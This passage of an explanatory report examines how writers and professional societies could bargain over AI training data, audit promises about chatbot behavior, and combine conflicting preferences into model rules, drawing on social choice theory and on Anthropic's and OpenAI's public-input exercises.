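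Books may be harder to replace too. *Stacked from One* (2026) compares models that continued their training with and without Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that its hosts took offline after allegations of infringement. The models without it were worse at predicting text, perhaps because professional writers had produced well-organized material with few errors. But taking the collection offline does not delete the copies that companies had already downloaded.

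Some developers have shown they can work without unlicensed text. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss model whose developers removed the pages of websites that had opted out, including pages collected before the opt-out. This removed more text in English than in other languages. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) offers eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, and models trained on it performed about as well as comparable early Llama models from Meta. Authors who published under open licences have already given up their right to refuse most such uses.

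Developers can also have models write new training material. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that was trained largely on synthetic data, much of it from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and outperformed GPT-4o on some science and mathematics tests. But in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that rare information gradually disappeared when each model learned mainly from the previous model's output. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues later avoided this collapse by keeping the human text and adding synthetic text to it, which a developer that already holds a large archive can also do.

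The developer could also hire other experts, which limits what the lawyers can ask for. If retired solicitors would write equivalent explanations for £500,000, the society could cost the developer no more than that by withholding its articles. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) uses game theory to study a similar case, in which a firm decides how much data to share with an AI company that can buy expert data instead.

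So the lawyers have little leverage over notice periods, which anyone can look up in the legislation. They have more leverage over information the developer cannot find in an old copy, such as unpublished records of which defences succeed in court, or explanations of a law that changed last month. A chatbot that looks up documents while it answers needs current articles every day, so a society that controlled access to those articles could threaten to withdraw it at any time. The ratings that shape behavior directly are the easiest to replace, because the developer can hire other raters or have the model rank its own answers.

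### When refusing together is illegal

A representative body gains leverage by getting many contributors to withhold their work at the same time, but competition law may forbid this when the contributors are independent businesses. Employees can usually strike through a union, but freelance writers and self-employed lawyers who agree on a price, or agree not to sell until a buyer meets it, may be operating a cartel.

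In the 1980s, about a hundred private lawyers in Washington who defended people too poor to pay stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within two weeks. In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal price-fixing, even though the lawyers argued that better pay would mean a better defence for their clients. The same reasoning might apply to housing lawyers who withheld their articles to help tenants.

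Vincent and colleagues suggest in their 2025 proposal for collective bargaining that competition law may be the most basic obstacle, since producers who fear prosecution may never organize. They want competition authorities in the United States, Canada and Europe to confirm that joint bargaining over AI training is legal, or to create a "safe harbor", a rule that protects groups meeting certain conditions. They add that American states could help, because federal competition law generally exempts private conduct that a state has authorized and supervises.

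A statement from a regulator would reassure members but might not protect them from a private lawsuit, so legislation would be safer. The legislation's wording would matter to a society that cared about a chatbot's behavior, because an exemption for negotiating "fair payment" might not cover refusing to license until the chatbot mentions tenants' defences.

Regulators may also attach conditions to a safe harbor. The American music societies ASCAP and BMI can sell blanket licences, but under court-supervised settlements dating from 1941 they must license anyone who applies, and a judge sets the fee if the two sides cannot agree. A safe harbor on those terms would let the housing lawyers bargain together, but they could no longer refuse to grant a licence.

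### Knowing what the developer used

The lawyers can't bring a claim over past training unless they can show the developer used their articles. In the bargaining example, proof might raise their chance of winning from 20 to 40 percent and the developer's expected legal cost from £10 million to £20 million. Developers therefore have a financial reason to keep their sources secret, besides any wish to hide them from competitors.

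In Britain, Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for a law requiring AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works used in training, in enough detail for creators to recognize their own and negotiate licences. It passed the 10,000 signatures needed for a government reply. The government answered on 27 August 2026 that more transparency could help rightholders, but that it had not decided whether to legislate. It is still considering what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide.

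The level of detail that developers disclose largely determines which contributors benefit. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but under the official template this names the largest websites they scraped, not every work. A national newspaper could probably find itself in such a list, but a housing lawyer with a small website could not. A searchable index of web addresses would help her more, though she could still miss a copy of her article on a letting agent's website unless she could search the text as well.

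Even full disclosure would only strengthen contributors' claims, without telling them how the model behaves.

### How to check a promise

A music society can enforce a licence by auditing usage logs. If a streaming service reports four million plays and its servers recorded five million, the society bills it for the missing million. A promise about how a model will behave can't be checked with such a simple count, so the two sides have to agree on a test before they sign.

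The housing lawyers and the developer would have to decide which questions to ask and what counts as a mention, since one clear sentence might count but a link at the bottom of the page might not. They would also need to test the versions that letting agencies offer their customers. The questions would have to stay secret, or the developer could train the model to answer them correctly and change little else.

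Suppose the contract requires the chatbot to mention the defence in at least 95 percent of its answers. An auditor asks 200 questions and fails the chatbot if more than 15 answers omit it. A chatbot that just meets the standard would fail by chance about 4 percent of the time. One that omits the defence in 10 percent of its answers, twice as often as the contract allows, would fail about 86 percent of the time.

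The auditor must repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model, since new training can undo an old change. With twelve updates a year, a model that barely met the standard would have a 42 percent chance of failing at least once. The contract could require a second failure, on fresh questions, before any penalty. This would reduce the chance of an undeserved penalty to about 2 percent a year, but the developer of the worse model would now avoid a penalty after about a quarter of its updates.

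The penalty has to be large enough to offset the breaches that the auditor misses. If the developer saves £5 million by breaking its promise and faces a 73 percent chance of being caught, it will still profit on average unless the penalty exceeds about £6.8 million. English courts can refuse to enforce a penalty out of all proportion to the interest it protects, and the developer might point out that its breach cost the lawyers nothing. The society could instead keep the right to cancel the licence, though this would do little to deter a developer that no longer needed the articles.

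A breach harms the bricklayer, who did not sign the contract. Under English law, a contract can give outsiders the right to enforce it if it identifies them, even as a class such as "tenants who receive a notice drafted by the chatbot". The developer would surely resist such a clause, since it could bring thousands of claims. But without it, the society could waive the breach in return for a higher fee, and the bricklayer could do nothing about it.

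### Whom do the auditors answer to?

At the end of 2026, outside auditing of AI models is expanding, but mainly for safety and security. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) reports that companies set up their own controls and submit them to internal and independent outside reviews.

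The six companies have since agreed to dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The controls cover a narrow part of model behavior. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said they should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could confirm that a chatbot meets this standard without testing how it answers questions about eviction.

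The companies choose and pay the auditors, and their boards review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). The companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Directors who are independent of the managers may ask hard questions, but they still answer to the company's owners. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and she would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

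Government testers have a better claim to act for the public. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials mainly wanted to understand the models' security implications before release. These officials answer to American voters through elections, but not to people in other countries.

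None of these published arrangements lets contributors or the public choose an auditor, set a test or demand to see the results. Members of European collecting societies have at least the first power on paper, because the 2014 directive gives the general assembly the final say over who audits the society. To get the same power over a chatbot, the housing lawyers would have to win a licence term that lets them appoint the auditor, and pay for the audit out of their fees.

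## Can many people's preferences be combined into rules for a model?

A representative body would have to decide what to ask for, even if it had enough leverage to obtain any rule it wanted. Collecting societies have combined their members' claims since the nineteenth century, but those claims are mostly about money, which can be split in any proportion. A general-purpose model often needs one rule for everyone.

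### Why behavior is harder to share out than money

Suppose a society licenses text from 50 publishers, who supply 70 percent of it, and 950 individual writers, who supply the other 30 percent. The society earns €1 million and pays by the amount of text, so each publisher receives €14,000 and each writer about €316. If the writers think they deserve 40 percent of the money, the two sides can settle on 35 percent.

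The developer then asks how its chatbot should respond when a landlord requests an eviction notice. The publishers want it to draft the notice and add nothing (rule A). The writers want it to draft the notice and mention that the tenant can contest the eviction (rule B).

| Method | Publishers | Writers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money by amount of text | €700,000 | €300,000 | Both groups receive something |
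| Votes by amount of text | 70% | 30% | Rule A |
| One vote per member | 5% | 95% | Rule B |

The chatbot could follow rule A for seven landlords in ten and rule B for the other three, but this would satisfy hardly anyone. Each tenant receives only one letter, and a tenant whose letter left out his defence gains nothing from the letters that included it. Some behavior does allow a compromise. People who disagree about how long a warning should be could settle on one line instead of a page, but they can't split the difference on whether to give a warning at all.

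When there are only two options and each person has one vote, the case for following the majority is strong. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority voting is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one extra vote break a tie. But May's theorem takes the list of voters as given, so it doesn't settle whether the society should count publishers by head or by the amount they wrote, or whether tenants should have a vote.

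Votes about money can go wrong too. If three members vote on how to divide €90, equal shares of €30 lose to a split of €45, €45 and nothing, because two members gain. That split loses to €65, nothing and €25, which in turn loses to equal shares. Collecting societies avoid this by adopting a distribution key in advance and making it hard to change. Members can usually put up with a key they dislike because it still pays them something, whereas a rule about behavior may give the losing side nothing.

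### When majorities run in a circle

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to help him fight an eviction without a lawyer. The chatbot could refuse and tell him to find a lawyer, answer with caution by explaining the general rules, or answer fully by drafting his defence. A society's 100 members rank these options as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Refuse | Caution | Full |
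| 33 | Caution | Full | Refuse |
| 32 | Full | Refuse | Caution |

The 35 fear that the tenant could lose his home because of bad advice. The 32 want the chatbot to answer him fully, but would rather it refuse than give a partial answer that leaves him unprepared for court.

Refusing beats caution by 67 votes to 33, and caution beats a full answer by 68 to 32, but a full answer beats refusing by 65 to 35. Whichever option the society chooses, about two-thirds of its members would prefer the one that beats it. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, described this problem in 1785.

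The person who sets the agenda can now choose the result without miscounting a vote or breaking a rule. If members first compare refusing with caution and then compare the winner with a full answer, they end up with a full answer. If they start with caution against a full answer, they end up refusing. If they start with a full answer against refusing, they end up with caution.

A society could use a counting method that always produces a winner, such as the Borda count, which gives an option two points for every first place and one for every second place. Here refusing gets 102 points, caution 101 and a full answer 97. Refusing wins, even though 65 of the 100 members prefer a full answer to a refusal.

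Different voting methods can choose different winners from the same rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three respected methods each choose a different winner. The methods are the Borda count; instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes; and ranked pairs, which breaks the circle of majority preferences by ignoring the narrowest majority in it. A society that agrees to let the members decide therefore also has to agree on how to count their votes.

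### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could avoid such problems altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his answer. Suppose a group of people rank at least three options, with ties allowed. No method of turning their rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
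- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts that option higher.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- The collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Majority voting on each pair of options can fail to produce a ranking, because majorities may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Borda count fails the condition that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, because the gap in points between them depends partly on where people place a third.

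Under the theorem, every method goes wrong for some sets of rankings, but not necessarily for those people really hold, which may be orderly. Refusing, caution and a full answer have a natural order, from least help to most. If the 32 members who want a full answer made caution their second choice, caution would beat refusing by 65 to 35 and a full answer by 68 to 32. In work published in 1958 and earlier, the economist Duncan Black studied preferences of this kind, in which everyone has a favourite point on a common scale and likes options less the further they are from it. With such preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves people's preferences closer to this pattern.

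Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings. If members grade each option as good, acceptable or bad, a society can order the options by their median grades and meet versions of all five conditions. Arrow acknowledged this possibility late in life. Grading works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable", and the median doesn't reflect how strongly a minority objects. If 51 members rate an answer 6 out of 10 and 49 rate it 0, the median is 6.

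Averaging the ratings would reflect a dissenting rater's view, but it would also reward exaggeration. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two raters give an answer 6 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the third rater reports 3, the average is 5. If she reports 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what she wants. The median is 6 in both cases, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

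A society can drop one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem and still have a reasonable method for combining preferences, so people who conclude from the theorem that the idea of a popular will makes no sense go too far. But the society can't claim that its method is neutral. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) accepts that the theorem does not transfer directly to AI training, which uses scores instead of rankings, but likewise argues that any way of combining conflicting preferences involves a choice of values.

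### The vote inside the training

AI developers already choose how to combine people's preferences, though they usually don't describe it as a choice. When they train a chatbot from human feedback, they use raters' choices between pairs of answers to build a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. The standard method assumes that everyone shares one set of preferences and treats disagreement as error. But even trained raters often disagree. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) cite disagreement rates of 37 and 23 percent from two earlier projects.

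Conitzer and colleagues argue that when raters disagree, this training in effect combines their preferences in an opaque way. They want developers to draw on social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, in deciding whom to ask, what to ask and how to count the replies. They leave open whether every rater should count equally, since some may know more than others.

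*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard training would rank answers in the same order as a Borda count, a voting method, if the developer had unlimited comparisons and could give each answer its own score. The 100 members in the eviction example would therefore train the chatbot to lean toward refusing, because of a one-point difference. This method favours answers that most people find tolerable over answers that divide them. This may be a sensible way to handle conflict, but it can also make a chatbot bland.

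It also gives some power to whoever supplies the answers. Suppose the raters see two cautious answers that differ only in wording, and everyone slightly prefers the first. With four answers to rank, a first place is worth three points. The preferred cautious answer now gets 201 points, refusing gets 169, a full answer 129 and the other cautious answer 101. A cautious answer has overtaken refusing, although nobody has changed their mind about what the chatbot should do. Language models produce many such near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to groups of similar answers, but someone must still decide which answers count as similar.

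Simple comparisons reveal little about how much people care. Suppose 60 people think a full answer is slightly better than a cautious one, rating them 0.6 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 rate the full answer 0 and the cautious one 1. The average rating is 0.36 for the full answer and 0.70 for the cautious one, but if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, the full answer wins 60 to 40. If the 60 instead reveal their weak preference by choosing inconsistently, picking the full answer only 73 percent of the time, it wins 44 percent of all comparisons and the cautious answer comes out ahead.

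In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much satisfaction can be lost when a model is trained on many people's preferences. They compare the best average satisfaction a model could achieve with what training achieves in the worst case. The gap depends on β, a number that is higher when people choose more consistently. When β is large and each person makes one comparison, any method can fall short of the best result by a factor of about β/2, and standard training by at least about β. Developers also penalize the model for moving far from where it started, and with that limit the factor for standard training can grow exponentially. These worst cases do not show how much satisfaction is lost with an ordinary chatbot. Asking each person for more than one comparison can help. Halpern and colleagues report that under certain conditions, two per person give enough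 information about the mix of preferences to pursue other goals, such as favouring answers with broad support.

### What happens to minorities

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested how well a single reward model predicts the choices of two groups with different tastes. They used GPT-4 to simulate the raters, varied the ratio of the two groups in the training data, and measured how often the reward model picked the answer each group preferred.

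| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A minority that made up a third of the raters already did slightly worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. Real groups may have more in common than the simulated ones, so they might lose less. But being outnumbered matters most when the minority knows something the majority doesn't. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which is about labelling hateful posts, cites an argument that the majority may be systematically wrong when few raters belong to the group under attack. Likewise, people who have never faced eviction might rate a letter as polite and clear without noticing what it leaves out.

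Training can then exaggerate the majority's lead. Xiao and colleagues imagine that 51 percent of raters prefer one answer and 49 percent another. The reward model gives the first a slightly higher score, and a chatbot trained only to maximize its score would give that answer every time. The penalty for moving away from the starting model softens this. For two answers, the result is:

new odds = starting odds × e^(score difference ÷ penalty)

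With a 51–49 split, the score difference is about 0.04. The table shows how often the trained chatbot would give the majority's answer, depending on how often the starting model gave it.

| Strength of penalty | Starting model gave it 50% of the time | Starting model gave it 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 93% |

A strong penalty preserves whatever bias the starting model had, and a weak one nearly eliminates the minority's answer. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse". They replaced the usual penalty with one that rewards variety, which reduced the mismatch between the chatbot's answers and the reward model's preferences by 29 percent on one small model and 41 percent on another. Matching proportions makes sense for questions of taste, but not for questions of fact, such as a tenant's court deadline.

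Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, uses no scores and trains a model to write answers that raters would prefer to those of any competing model. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that scores can represent majority preferences only if those preferences contain no circle, such as a majority preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In their model of how people rank answers, circles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, even with only three raters. That result assumes that every ranking has some chance of occurring, and real preferences may be more orderly.

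When majority preferences form a circle, Nash learning mixes the answers. For the 100 members in the eviction example, it would have the chatbot refuse 36 percent of the time, answer with caution 30 percent and answer fully 34 percent. No other mix would beat this one on average. But a tenant who asked five times would have an 87 percent chance of getting at least one full answer, so the members who wanted the chatbot to refuse would get very little. Mixing protects minorities when majorities disagree with each other, but minorities need protection more when one answer beats every other by a majority. In that case, even if the majority is only 51 to 49, Nash learning without a penalty gives only the winning answer.

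### Personal settings, separate models and guarantees

The circle disappears if the tenant can choose how much help he gets. Personal settings also solve a problem with style. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer formal answers, 60 percent prefer detailed ones and 60 percent prefer plain wording, and these tastes are unrelated. A chatbot that follows the majority on all three would fully satisfy only about 22 percent of users.

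Settings work less well when they affect someone other than the user. For example, the landlord would turn off the warning about tenants' rights, and the bricklayer would receive the resulting letter. Halpern and colleagues also mention that a chatbot fitted to each user may narrow what users read and reinforce what they already think, and they note calls to limit personalization. A society could let users choose the tone of a letter but not whether it mentions a legal defence. It would still need to decide collectively which settings to allow, but its members would have fewer things to agree on.

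Communities could also have separate models. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. They also warn that it may divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that AIs with different goals may come into conflict. For example, if landlords and tenants had separate chatbots, both could be used in the same eviction case. Each might serve its own users well, but the tenant would still receive a letter written by the landlords' chatbot.

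Even if each community has its own model, there are still minorities within each community. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) examines models adapted to the opinions of 13 American demographic groups. The same amount of data and training helped some groups more than others. Within each group, training favoured the most popular answer and rejected the rest, including answers that a large minority had chosen. People who did not fit any of the 13 groups had no model.

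A single model can avoid some of this by presenting several views. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) distinguishes this approach from steering a model toward one perspective and from matching the proportions of views in a population. A list of views would be a good answer to whether rent control is fair, but it can't settle the dispute over the tenant's defence, because a model that includes the full answer in its list has still given it.

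Some disputes therefore need one rule for everyone, and a minority may need protection from that rule. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a method that sorts raters into groups by their choices, builds a reward model for each group, and repeatedly improves the chatbot for whichever group is worst off. They measured how often each group would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's. When the groups were equal in size, standard training scored between 52 and 54 percent for the less well served group in two of three tests, and for one of two similar groups in the third. Their method raised these scores to between 56 and 60 percent and slightly improved the other groups' scores.

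A minority gets less protection as it shrinks. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that, in tests on film reviews, the minority's score under this method dropped by 12.33 percent when its share of raters fell from 20 percent to 1 percent. A newer method, which learns what the groups have in common, limited the drop to 5.53 percent.

The groups in such experiments often have compatible preferences. In one test by Chakraborty and colleagues, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, so a short, positive review pleased both. Other preferences conflict, as when a landlord wants no warning and a tenant needs one.

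Choosing the option that is best for the worst-off group also rewards exaggeration. Suppose landlords rate a letter with the warning 6 out of 10 and one without it 8, while tenants rate them 9 and 2. The method chooses the letter with the warning, because its lowest rating is 6 instead of 2. If the landlords report 1 instead of 6, the method drops the warning. Landlords are a minority too, so a society that promises to protect minorities must specify which minorities it will protect and from what. It could instead adopt a few rules that no vote can change, such as a tenant's right to be told about his defence. Such rules are harder to manipulate, but somebody has to write them, and mistakes would be hard to correct.

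### How an agreed rule becomes training

Members can agree on a rule and still disagree about the answers it requires. For example, they might disagree about whether it requires a chatbot to add a warning to a particular eviction notice.

| | Should it warn when a notice looks invalid? | Does this notice look invalid? | Should it add a warning here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
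| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority is inconsistent even though each member is consistent. If the society votes on a written rule and applies it, the chatbot gives the warning. But if the developer instead asks the same three people to rate the finished answers, it trains the chatbot to leave the warning out. A society therefore needs to decide whether its vote on the rule or its members' ratings take priority.

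Suppose it chooses the written rule, and the developer adds the rule to the model's constitution. In the original version of this method, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, a model writes an answer, receives a principle picked from the constitution, and revises the answer to fit. It repeats this with other principles, and the developer uses the final answer for training. A model also compares pairs of answers using some of the principles, and the developer trains the reward model on its choices.

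A rule can have little effect when it is one of many. If a constitution had 50 principles and the process picked four at random, with repeats allowed, the eviction rule would have an 8 percent chance of affecting any given answer. The developer could fix this by writing training examples about evictions, but members would have to know that these were needed. The model also has to interpret the rule, including what counts as a warning.

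Even when all raters agree, a reward model may rank answers wrongly. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can give the lower score to the answer that every rater preferred. The model uses the same few settings to score all answers, so what it learns from common comparisons can override what it learns from a rarer one. For example, if raters prefer shorter answers in thousands of other comparisons, the model may learn that shorter is better and score the notice without a warning above the one with it. Later work extended the result to more complex reward models. The proof doesn't show how often such errors occur.

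Conitzer and colleagues propose an explicit vote. A jury, rather than one rater, would rank the possible answers to each question, and a stated voting method would combine the rankings before training began. A society could then bargain over the voting method as well as the rule. In another version, the developer would train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combine the predictions for a sample that matches everyone the chatbot affects. This could give weight to tenants who had never rated anything. But the developer would use a prediction of the bricklayer's view instead of asking him to vote, and he would have no obvious way to correct a wrong prediction.

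Members would need separate results for each affected group to see what survived the training. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on diverse preferences, warns that studies can use demographic data without measuring how well a model serves any particular group. Small samples would also make a group's results imprecise. If a panel of 100 raters included eight tenants and half of them approved of the chatbot's letters, the margin of error for tenants in general would be about 35 percentage points either way.

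## Do citizens' panels and company consultations represent the public better?

The bricklayer facing eviction can't join the housing lawyers' society, but a lottery could pick him for a citizens' panel, a group that resembles the population, hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations. AI companies more often hold consultations, in which people answer questions online, usually without meeting one another, and the company decides what to do with the answers. The bricklayer could take part in either without having contributed anything to a model.

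### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, trained a model on rules that members of the public had helped to write. Earlier that year, CIP had set up "Alignment Assemblies" to explore how society could influence AI development.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but not race. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends and family, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made the answers more usable, but it left out the members of the public least familiar with the technology.

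Participants were invited to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). They voted on short statements through Polis, the website that the choirs later used. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of which came from Anthropic's own constitution. Anyone who had voted on 30 statements could add more. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

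The researchers then removed duplicates and anything nonsensical, hateful, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They treated a statement as irrelevant if a constitution could not put it into practice. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. This was accurate, but removing the statement excluded a demand about the product as a whole, because the exercise covered only the text of its rules.

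To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by their votes, with about a third in the smaller group. Each statement's score was the share of the larger group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the smaller group that did. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution at the time. The cut-off score was 0.723. The table shows how the rule would treat two invented statements with the same overall support.

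| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone agrees | Score | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive statement | 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.67 | No |
| Shared statement | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because a third of the participants could block a statement that the other two-thirds supported. But the rule protects only the groups that the software finds. If 5 percent of each group were tenants at risk of eviction, and all of them opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.90 and pass easily.

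The cut-off was also less exact than it looks. If participants had spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each statement would have received about 140 votes, roughly 50 of them from the smaller group. With 50 votes, 80 percent agreement has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so chance probably determined which statements near the cut-off passed.

Under the adopted rules, the model should be objective, give clear answers and be adaptable to people with disabilities. The statements that failed because the groups disagreed included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues found that participants mostly agreed about how a chatbot should behave. But the selection rule favoured agreement, and many of the adopted principles are uncontroversial. The participants did not decide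 what the model should do when two principles conflict, as helpfulness and impartiality might when a landlord asks for a frightening letter. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

### What the public's rules changed

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The models scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 percent correct) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent). People who compared the models' answers found no clear difference in helpfulness. The gap in harmlessness was small, equivalent to one model winning about 53 of every 100 comparisons.

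The clearest difference was in a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a text doesn't give enough information to answer a question. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability, which its constitution mentioned and Anthropic's did not.

It also responded differently to some controversial questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the public's model declined political questions more often, which made its answers 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions across the political spectrum. Following a rule that people want, such as staying impartial, can therefore make a model less representative of their opinions.

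These results are evidence that the public's rules affected behavior, though Huang and colleagues did not measure how reliably the model followed each rule. They also used the same training questions for both models, so a rule on a subject those questions rarely covered may have had little effect.

The model was an experiment, and Anthropic decided what to take from it. In March 2024 the company announced that it had added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This documented change to a commercial product was limited to that one principle.

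Gilad Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 does not mention the exercise. Abiri argues that Anthropic proved public input was feasible and then ignored the evidence. He notes that the public's constitution shared only about half its concepts with Anthropic's. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks Anthropic staff and external reviewers and lists several Claude models among its authors.

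The Claude 3 principle shows that Anthropic did not completely ignore the experiment. Abiri's stronger point is that publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it affects. The 1,002 participants had no right to a reply when Anthropic replaced the rules, and most of them probably never knew about the change.

### OpenAI asks about the Model Spec

OpenAI's consultation began with examples instead of rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each request, and explained their choices. They had to be able to read English but could write their explanations in their own languages. About a third lived in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's population.

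The participants did not review the Model Spec itself. To find out whether they agreed with it, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec and compared its rankings with theirs. The rankings matched about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure depends on how the model interpreted the Spec, parts of which can be read in several ways. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced its rankings. The model may therefore have agreed with the participants partly because it had learned what people tend to like.

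OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then judged whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as participants' wish for the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they supported the final proposals.

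Staff then reviewed the proposals and decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, describes one adopted change. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of particular people. The new wording allows political content for a broad audience, regardless of topic, politician or party. OpenAI (2025) included the new wording in the October version of the Spec. Under this wording, a model may write a speech for a candidate, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

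OpenAI did not adopt the participants' more ambitious requests. According to OwnYourAI, many participants favoured allowing more tailored political content, and a large share wanted adults to be able to generate erotica. The company rejected the political request because of the risk of mass manipulation and deferred the one on erotica until it had done more research and product work. The October Spec still barred both, except for sexual content in artistic, scientific and similar contexts.

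There is a good case for OpenAI's decision on political targeting. A participant who sees one persuasive letter may reasonably find it harmless, but a campaign could use the same permission to send a different letter to every voter. OpenAI says its study revealed preferences about individual requests and did not necessarily prompt people to consider these wider effects. That is also a weakness in the study's design. OpenAI asked people for quick judgments and then overruled them because they lacked context, whereas a citizens' panel could have heard from an election official and a campaigner before deciding.

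The change to the political wording is some evidence that public input had an effect, but it clarified a rule rather than reversing one. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its chain of command, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users cannot switch off. OpenAI did not report any test of how the new wording affected its models' answers.

OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the participants wanted in more detail. It collected about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests, some of which participants had written themselves. In one request, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Participants wanted the chatbot to warn him about the law and challenge the stereotype. Some also wanted it to state a moral objection, while others wanted a neutral tone.

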